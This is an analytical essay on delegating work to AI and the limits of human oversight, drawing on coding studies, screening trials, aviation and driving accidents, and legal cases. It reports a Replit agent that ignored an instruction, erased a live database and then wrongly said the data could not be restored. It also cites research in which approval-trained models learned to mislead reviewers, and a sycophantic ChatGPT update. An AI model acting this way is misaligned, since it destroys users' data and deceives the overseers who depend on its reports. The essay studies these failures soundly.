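AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write by much more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when they adopted AI tools. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Together they were associated with 180% more commits, the batches of changes that developers record as they work, but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Agents that work alongside a developer were associated with 741% more lines of code, but only 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

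Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage of production needs some human effort. Where AI does the work at a stage, its usable output is

min(a, φ × h)

Here a is the amount the AI produces, h is the time people spend reviewing, and φ is how much they can review per unit of time. Output beyond φh, the most they can review in that time, adds nothing. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the effort at the next is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work.

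Suppose 1% more code initially yields 0.5% more finished changes when human effort stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort is 0.25, doubling the code raises finished changes by about 21%, and even an unlimited supply cannot raise them by more than about 26%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first doubling, and generating code faster after that adds little unless people also review faster or the code needs less review.

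This explanation is plausible, but the data don't show that review is the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues inferred the elasticity from how the gains shrink between stages, without measuring reviewers' time. The gains could also shrink because AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or because a team that publishes once a month puts more features into each release, which still counts as one release. The model also assigns no value to unreviewed AI output, but the company that He and colleagues studied merged a good deal of it.

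Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't increase. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet. The study's only evidence of quality was ratings and downloads, and it doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use.

### Timing developers with and without AI

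Counts of pull requests and releases don't show how long the work took. METR tried to measure that in early 2025 by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on tasks that experienced developers had chosen from their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers timed whole tasks, so this figure should include their checking. Delegation apparently added more time than it saved for those developers using those tools.

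That result is now out of date. METR (2026) repeated the trial, starting in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time (range: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers an estimated 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

METR distrusts the new figures and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to tell how long a task had taken.

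METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, but METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. One reason for caution is that people take on different tasks when they have AI. A researcher may build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken her three days by hand, but she hasn't gained three days if she would never have built it without AI. For a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value they were creating, although the answers are still self-reports.

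### Errors that surface later

None of these studies measures L, the loss from a missed error, over the error's full life. METR timed developers only until they finished, so it didn't count a colleague's review or a later repair. He et al. looked for follow-up fixes within 14 days, but some errors take months or years to surface, as when a patch spoils a program's design.

The research on longer-term effects is mixed. He and colleagues cite studies in which AI-written code contained more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder), developers rewrote agents' code more often, and the extra maintenance fell on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues in which developers had no more difficulty extending code that others had written with AI's help.

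A company that leaves out late errors can behave like the engineer who bears only part of the loss. Suppose 50 of the 200 minutes are lost within two weeks and the other 150 later. A manager who judges reviews by the first two weeks will conclude that they save more time than they take only above an error rate of 94%, even if she cares about every minute. To find the real figure, she would have to trace each later failure to the change that caused it and record whether anyone had reviewed that change. She would also need to pick some changes at random for a full review, since otherwise the reviewed changes may be the riskier ones.

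## When does delegation make professional operations safer, and when more dangerous?

Work can become safer even as supervisors get worse at catching a machine's errors, because a better machine makes fewer of them. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, overlooks this when it claims that "capability and oversight risk rise together". The article is probably right that people who rely on a very good system lose some of the skill they need to correct it. But the harm to patients, clients and the public comes from errors that nobody catches, and the number of those depends on how often the machine errs as well as how well people check it.

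### Harmful errors per 1,000 cases

An error can get through in two ways. The AI system can make it and the supervisor can miss it, or staff can make it themselves while the system is unavailable. Let p be the AI's error rate, q the share of its errors that supervisors catch, m the error rate of staff working unaided, and u the share of cases in which the AI is unavailable. The number of harmful errors per 1,000 cases is then

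1,000 × [(1 − u) × p × (1 − q) + u × m]

In an invented example, an organisation replaces a mediocre AI system with a good one. After a few years, its staff check the system's output less and have lost much of their ability to do the work without it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Share of AI errors that supervisors catch | 80% | 30% |
| Error rate of unaided staff | 5% | 15% |
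| Harmful errors per 1,000 cases if AI is unavailable in 2% | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Harmful errors per 1,000 cases if AI is unavailable in 5% | 12.0 | 14.2 |

When staff handle 2% of cases, the old system handles 980 of every 1,000 and gets 49 wrong, of which supervisors miss 9.8. Staff get one of their 20 cases wrong, so 10.8 errors remain in total. The new system gets 9.8 cases wrong, of which supervisors miss 6.9, and staff now get three of their 20 wrong, for a total of 9.9. The organisation is slightly safer, even though its people have become worse at both catching the AI's errors and handling cases themselves. When staff handle 5% of cases, their lost skill causes five extra errors, more than the better AI prevents. The two effects cancel out when staff handle about 3% of cases.

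A manager can use the same calculation to decide what to fix first. If the AI is unavailable in 2% of cases, getting supervisors to catch 80% of errors again would prevent about five harmful errors per 1,000 cases, while restoring their unaided skill would prevent two. If the AI is unavailable in 5% of cases, either change would prevent about five.

Either system leads to far fewer errors than the 50 per 1,000 cases that staff with a 5% error rate would make if they did everything themselves and nobody checked. A critic who says the organisation has become more dangerous and a manager who says AI has made it safer could therefore both be right, because the critic is comparing it with last year and the manager with the time before it used AI.

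The formula treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that the cases without AI are ordinary ones. But a system may hand back the cases it can't handle, which are often hard for people too. Outages also cluster, so 5% could mean one case in 20 every day, or 18 days a year on which overstretched staff do everything by hand. And some work can wait. A law firm whose drafting system fails in the morning can draft the contract that afternoon, but a hospital can't delay treating sepsis.

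The fall in unaided skill in the invented example is also much steeper than the disputed drop among the Polish endoscopists. Few organisations measure all four quantities, which they must do to know which column describes them.

### A hundred thousand mammograms

The best evidence that delegation can improve safety comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or medium scores, two read those with high scores, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or the usual double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

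*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers diagnosed afterwards.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
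| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. If the method saved work by overlooking dangerous tumours, there would be more interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

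There was no such excess. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. The news reports *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer) and *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (AJMC, 2026) credit AI with reducing these later diagnoses by 12%. But the rates work out at about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

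AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer turned up later, which leaves about 65 to explain. Some were probably tumours that the next screening round would have caught in time. Others may never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The trial covered a single screening round, so it can't show how many were of each kind, and Sánchez notes that its outcomes included neither deaths nor overdiagnosis. Somewhat reassuringly, the additional invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and AI did not find more of the least aggressive early growths.

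In colonoscopy, the number of findings may also be a poor measure of a system's benefit. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 17,604 examinations at a Chinese hospital in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when they used AI and 27.3% when they didn't, but the share of patients with advanced adenomas was nearly the same (5.6% with AI and 5.7% without).

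In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram and the AI mainly decided which ones a second radiologist would also read, so the trial delegated less than its results might suggest. According to a trial caption reprinted in Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*, radiologists read the images first without the AI's marks and then with them. They therefore formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw the suggested rating as they worked.

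Other programmes have had similar results in routine use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection per 1,000 rose from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark, and in Germany was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it, though neither comparison was randomised. A hospital still can't assume it will do as well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds that the accuracy of AI working alone varies so much between studies that each new programme has to test it on its own patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its system at 12 sites in the British health service, the system needed new thresholds because the new mammograms differed from the earlier ones.

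### Does a human supervisor always add safety?

MASAI had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it doesn't show what the radiologists added. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial from late 2023, did test GPT-4 alone, and it scored higher than the physicians. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

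Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%, so the physicians could have gained much more from using it.

Goh and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that AI should diagnose patients on its own. Human clinicians had already examined these patients and picked out the relevant findings, which is a large part of diagnosis. The scoring also rewarded complete written reasoning, at which language models excel, and losing a point does not necessarily mean a patient would be harmed. A quarter of the physicians had used a language model at most once. In a later trial with 92 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, those with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it on questions about how to manage a case.

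Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close the gap by changing how people and AI work together. They set up a version of GPT-4 to give its own view of a case, compare it with the clinician's, and comment on their disagreements. The clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Neither workflow's score differed significantly from the score of the AI alone.

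A better procedure therefore recovered most of the benefit that physicians in the first trial had wasted, but physicians still did not measurably improve on the AI's score. Both trials used versions of GPT-4, which newer models surpassed long ago, so the scores are out of date. The difficulty seen in the trials has probably grown, though, because a supervisor has to be very selective about overruling a system that is right most of the time.

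Suppose an AI system gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong. A supervisor who catches half of the errors corrects 40. If she also overrules 5% of the correct answers, she introduces 46 new errors, and the total rises from 80 to 86. If the system got 250 cases wrong, the same supervisor would correct 125 and introduce about 38. At these hypothetical rates, she improves the results only if the system's error rate is above roughly 9%. The earlier example of harmful errors assumed that supervisors never overrule correct answers.

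*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), the largest review of the question, pooled 106 experiments and found the pattern that this arithmetic predicts. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI helped when people were better at the task, but adding people usually hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%.

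The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of them asked people to choose between a few options, so they are weak evidence about tasks such as a lawyer revising a draft. They also counted all mistakes equally. In screening, a doctor who wrongly rejects the AI's all-clear will order an unnecessary test, while one who wrongly accepts it may miss a tumour. A supervisor who lowers average accuracy can still make patients safer if her extra mistakes lead to unnecessary tests rather than missed tumours. An organisation could aim for this by letting supervisors send a case for further examination but not dismiss a warning on their own.

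For some narrow tasks, health services have removed the human check. Diabetes can damage the retina, and since 2018 US regulators have allowed an AI system to screen for this damage without a specialist reading the images. In the main trial, which Sánchez describes, the system found 87.2% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. A specialist might do better on any one patient, but many people with diabetes never see one. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young patients to an AI examination during their regular diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had been examined, compared with 22% of the second.

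If a specialist finds 95% of disease but only half of the patients turn up, she finds fewer than 48 of every 100 cases. A machine that examines everyone and finds 87% of disease finds 87 of those cases. Requiring a human to check each result would protect patients from the machine's mistakes but leave many of them unexamined. Autonomy is better in this comparison because the task is narrow, researchers have measured the error rate, and people with a positive result then see a doctor.

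The evidence on breast screening is less settled. In a 2026 trial reported by cancer.fr, a French cancer website, AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a human reading them. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had planned to accept. The arrangement is workable in a country short of radiologists, but a poor choice where there are enough of them and frightening healthy women is a concern.

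People add most when they examine cases independently of the AI. Sánchez reports a small experiment with ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that an AI system missed, the typical reader found 71% when working without the AI, but only 39% when working with it. Combining the two gives less protection than two independent checks would, because the reader fails most often in the cases where the AI has already failed.

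### Air France 447

The classic example of a machine handing back control without warning is the crash of an Air France Airbus into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The plane was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and all 228 people on board died. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, because the speed readings no longer agreed. The flight controls also switched to a mode that did not protect against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain had left for his rest break a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls.

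One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but according to the BEA the crew never recognised the stall. The ice had blocked the probes for only about a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The out-of-the-loop problem explains part of this, but the BEA also found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped at very low measured speeds, so it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

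Other crews had lost their speed readings in much the same way and kept control, so the handover alone doesn't explain the crash. It was deadly because it surprised a crew who had never practised for it and had no time to think. Most professional work allows more time. A lawyer whose AI system fails halfway through a contract can stop and read the document. The closest parallels are in settings like intensive care, where the patient's condition keeps changing while the doctor works out what the machine has done.

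The accident also doesn't show that the flight would have been safer without an autopilot. Airline flying has become much safer over the decades as it became more automated, although better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed. In the earlier formula, u was tiny on this airline's flights and m was probably high. Counting errors per 1,000 flights would hardly reveal the problem, because a crash would count as one error.

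### The test car in Tempe

A person who watches a machine all day may fail in a different way. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it restarted its prediction of where she would go. Its developers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because the system raised so many false alarms.

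The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road.

Unlike the Air France co-pilots, she did not lack skill or practice, and the situation was easy to understand. She wasn't looking, so more driving lessons would not have helped. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It recorded operators on camera but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also disabled the car manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

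Uber had in effect removed several other safeguards and relied on one person to stay attentive, which Mackworth's observers couldn't do for half an hour. Developers of office software make the same kind of decision when they let an agent act on live data and count on an approval button to stop it. What would happen if nobody was paying attention is a better guide to the safety of such an arrangement than the number of people who could intervene. In Tempe, the car would barely slow down.

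### A deleted database

An AI agent can quickly make a change that nobody asked for. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that erased a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Mitchell and colleagues cite the case as an example of agents deleting files.

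The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep its customers' development databases separate from their live ones.

Unlike the operator in Tempe, Lemkin was paying attention. He was working with the agent closely enough to discover the damage and post about it. But he could only review the command after it had run, so q, the share of errors a supervisor catches in time, was zero however carefully he read. His instruction didn't help either, because the agent was still technically able to do what he had forbidden. The database survived because somebody had built a way to undo the change.

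This was one person's project, known mostly from his posts and the company's response, so it can't show how often agents do such things. It does suggest that delegation is more dangerous when an agent's actions are hard to reverse. An engineer who approves a bad change to the export button can undo it the next day. But if the same agent can delete customer records or send money, reviewing its work afterwards won't prevent the harm, so the organisation has to restrict what the agent can do or have a reliable way to recover.

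### When everyone makes the same mistake

Doctors who work independently make different mistakes, and a colleague can often catch them. If a thousand doctors use the same AI system, a flaw in it can affect all their patients at once. Sánchez describes a sepsis-prediction model from the health-records company Epic (not the system used at Duke) that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false.

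The doctors and nurses who used the model hadn't discovered this, and it's hard to see how they could have. Each saw one alert at a time, and a false alert looks much the same whether a model is wrong in 20% of alerts or 88%. Someone had to collect thousands of cases and count the false alerts to find the pattern, so supervising individual cases more carefully wouldn't have revealed it.

Another audit that Sánchez covers found a fault that was even harder to see from a single case. US health systems used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, and it estimated how ill people were from their past care costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to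 46.5%. The program had predicted costs accurately, as its developers intended, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the fault.

Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors will get past both. If they rely on the same system and it misleads them in the same cases, both may miss the same 20%. Two law firms on opposite sides of a contract could each ask the same model to check it and miss the same bad clause. Using a different company's model may help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, they found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

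Using one system everywhere also lets its developer correct a flaw for all users in one update, which would be impossible with a bad habit shared by a thousand doctors. Whether shared errors make an operation more dangerous therefore depends on how soon somebody notices them. The sepsis model and the program that relied on costs did harm because their users could not detect the errors and nobody else was checking for them.

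### Could careless approvals make later systems worse?

Mitchell and colleagues suggest how poor supervision could spread from one generation of AI systems to the next. Developers train models partly on human feedback, and they often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. Tired users approve things they haven't read. If a developer treats those approvals as signs of good work, training will favour whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users will then find it even easier to approve without reading, and the next round of training will use worse data.

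Nobody has tested the whole loop, which Mitchell and colleagues present only as a possibility, but there is evidence for one part of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) trained models to win approval from imperfect stand-ins for human judgement. The models got no better at their tasks, but people with a few minutes to check an answer became more likely to accept a wrong one, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

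Those cases show that training on approval can lead a model to produce whatever wins approval, but not that fatigue at work makes this worse, or that companies train agents on approvals from people who barely read what they approve. Developers of coding agents have better signals, including whether the tests pass and whether somebody reverses the change a week later. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers increasingly use feedback from other AI systems in place of human ratings. That would weaken the feedback loop but also give people less influence over what the systems learn.

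People inside a company could easily underestimate the risk. A developer who treated every click by Anthropic's paid testers as a considered judgement would conclude that most of them were willing to run dangerous commands.

To test the hypothesis, researchers could collect approvals from the same reviewers early and late in a long session, train one copy of a model on each set, and plant the same errors in tasks for both copies. If fresh reviewers then let more errors through from the copy trained on late approvals, the loop would be real. In the meantime, companies could check, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, whether an agent's reports become more confident and easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

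## Who answers for errors that the supervisor could not have caught?

Records of delegated work often show who approved each step, which makes it easy to find someone to blame after a harmful error. How much blame the approver deserves depends partly on whether they could have caught the error. Answering for an error can also mean explaining it, paying for the damage or being punished, and different people can be responsible for each. For example, a hospital can compensate a patient even if no nurse did anything wrong.

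### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on human supervision. They cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, but usually not a lawyer's drafting assistant or a coding agent. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable them to do five things:

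- (a) Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. Doctors who saw only single alerts from Epic's sepsis model had no good way to do this.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is not immunity, and even physicians trained to evaluate AI advice followed planted errors.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. The Duke nurses knew what a red card meant but couldn't tell a physician why the model had flagged his patient.
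- (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output. An employer can easily grant this power, but a supervisor who can't tell which outputs are wrong may make the results worse by using it.
- (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. This works only if someone notices the problem in time, and Replit's agent had erased the database before its user could object.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it. It also points out that the duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. A provider might put a warning in the manual while the deployer sets a workload that leaves no time to act on the warning.

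A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt the police and border authorities from it.

Deployers have their own duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't mention giving these people time, though a court might count that as support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use. These duties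 matter because an organisation can count errors across thousands of cases, which an individual supervisor can't.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force six days earlier (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps the same wording on competence and authority.

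Articles 14 and 26 place duties on companies and public bodies. Employers, courts and professional bodies decide under other rules whether an individual supervisor is at fault for missing an error.

### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 insist on human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has six steps:

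1. Governments want algorithms because they promise accuracy and consistency, but algorithms make errors, can be biased and don't adapt to unusual cases.
2. Policies respond by requiring a person to oversee individual decisions.
3. This protects people only if the overseer can tell when the algorithm is wrong and overrides it in those cases.
4. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
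5. The faults therefore remain, but the overseer's presence reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected.
6. When a system causes harm, its vendor and the agency's leaders can blame the overseer, who had little control over it.

For the fourth step, Green cites police in London who judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. US judges often overrode risk scores, but mainly to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. Explanations didn't solve the problem either, because in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

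This evidence is strong, but "reliably" is a high standard. A supervisor who catches a third of the errors still prevents harm, as long as she doesn't introduce as many by overruling correct answers. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Much of his evidence also concerns predictions. A judge deciding on bail can't look up whether the defendant will be arrested again, whereas many professionals can verify an AI system's work.

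Green illustrates the fifth step with *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing. The ruling is less contradictory than he suggests, since a score could change the sentence in close cases but not in clear ones. He is more convincing when he says that judges often can't tell how much a score has influenced them.

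The evidence for the sixth step is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies also had far more say than the investigators over whether the police used it.

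But Green describes the match as clearly incorrect, so the investigators could have caught it. The case is therefore a weaker example of an error that no supervisor could catch, but it still illustrates misplaced blame. The investigators' carelessness doesn't excuse the people who gave them such an unreliable tool, and a department can hold both groups responsible.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. This places responsibility on the people who can still choose a different system. But evidence gathered before launch can't show how carefully staff will check after two years of good results, so the agency would have to repeat the test. A private law firm has no electorate to approve its choice, although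 its clients or insurer could demand similar evidence.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called the overseer who is blamed for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. After the Tempe crash, for instance, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

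Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents could end up in the same position. They quote OpenAI, which told users "you're always in control" when it announced the launch of ChatGPT's agent. A user who doesn't know what the agent has done, or when to stop it, has much less control than that suggests.

Users may also be blamed for their instructions. The fruit-fly researchers debated how much of the scientific method to put in a prompt. With a short prompt, the agent makes its own assumptions, but spelling out every detail can take so much effort that delegation is no longer worthwhile. When an agent uses one fly to represent the whole group, a critic can always say that the prompt should have ruled that out.

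Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share responsibility for oversight. They recommend that builders:

- let users click on part of an output to see the steps and reasoning behind it;
- provide clear controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and explain what each one does;
- show experts on high-stakes tasks detailed records, and give novices alerts and simple summaries.

Deployers, in their view, should:

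- insist on access to logs and a right to independent assessment before they adopt an agent;
- decide in advance what counts as an incident, including the use of a wrong method;
- specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access or order it to repeat the work, and give those people enough time and training;
- organise checks by teams and by the whole organisation as well as by individual users.

Most of this is sensible, but Passi and Singh draw mainly on fieldwork in one laboratory and haven't tested whether their recommendations help people catch more errors. Showing users an agent's reasoning could even mislead them because, as Passi and Singh acknowledge, a model's account of its own work can be false. Showing a record of the commands the agent ran would be safer. Mitchell and colleagues also complain that oversight falls almost entirely on users, but Passi co-wrote that paper too, so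 it is not independent support.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Language models sometimes cite court cases that don't exist, and some lawyers have included these citations in their filings. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about such filings, including the well-known 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*. The list had about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company.

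National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which the defence lawyer's brief cited 60 cases, 14 of them invented. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The explanation the court demanded contained another false citation, and so did a further brief. The judge found that he had acted in bad faith. She entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, and in October she ordered him to pay almost $39,000 in fees and costs.

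Green's fourth step doesn't hold here, because any lawyer can find out whether a case exists. At two minutes each, the lawyer could have looked up all 60 in two hours. Reading them would have taken much longer, but the judge pointed out that lawyers must read the cases they rely on, whether or not they use AI. Lawyers also need to check the output of specialised tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which AI tools connected to legal databases hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

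It therefore seems fair to blame the lawyer, but much of the penalty fell on his client, who lost the case and was much less able to notice the error.

In another New York case, a lawyer let other people file documents through his court account, including papers he hadn't written or read. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that the court held he couldn't delegate his duty to take responsibility for them. He couldn't have caught an invented case in a document he never opened, but he chose not to open it. Similarly, we blame a drunk driver for choosing to drive, even if he was unable to brake by the time he saw the pedestrian.

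A Delaware case is harder to judge. In *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, Keckley (2026) reports that a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, accepted responsibility for the filing's errors but said he had received it at the last minute. A lawyer who receives a filing late has less time to check it, but can sometimes ask for an extension or refuse to sign.

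### A second per case

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A fairly simple program, not a language model, flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors could sign off the rejections in batches without opening a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay routine claims faster.

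At that pace nobody could have found a wrongful rejection. Five-minute reviews would have required 25,000 hours, or about 80 people working full time for the two months. One conscientious doctor could have opened every file assigned to her but would have reviewed only a tiny fraction of all the claims. The main responsibility therefore lies with whoever designed a process that depended on such quick approvals.

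The doctors still had a choice about what they signed. If a signature means to a patient that a doctor has reviewed the claim, a doctor who signs without reviewing it is answerable for that false assurance, even if she couldn't have caught a particular error. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she could have refused to sign without losing her job.

### The case for personal responsibility

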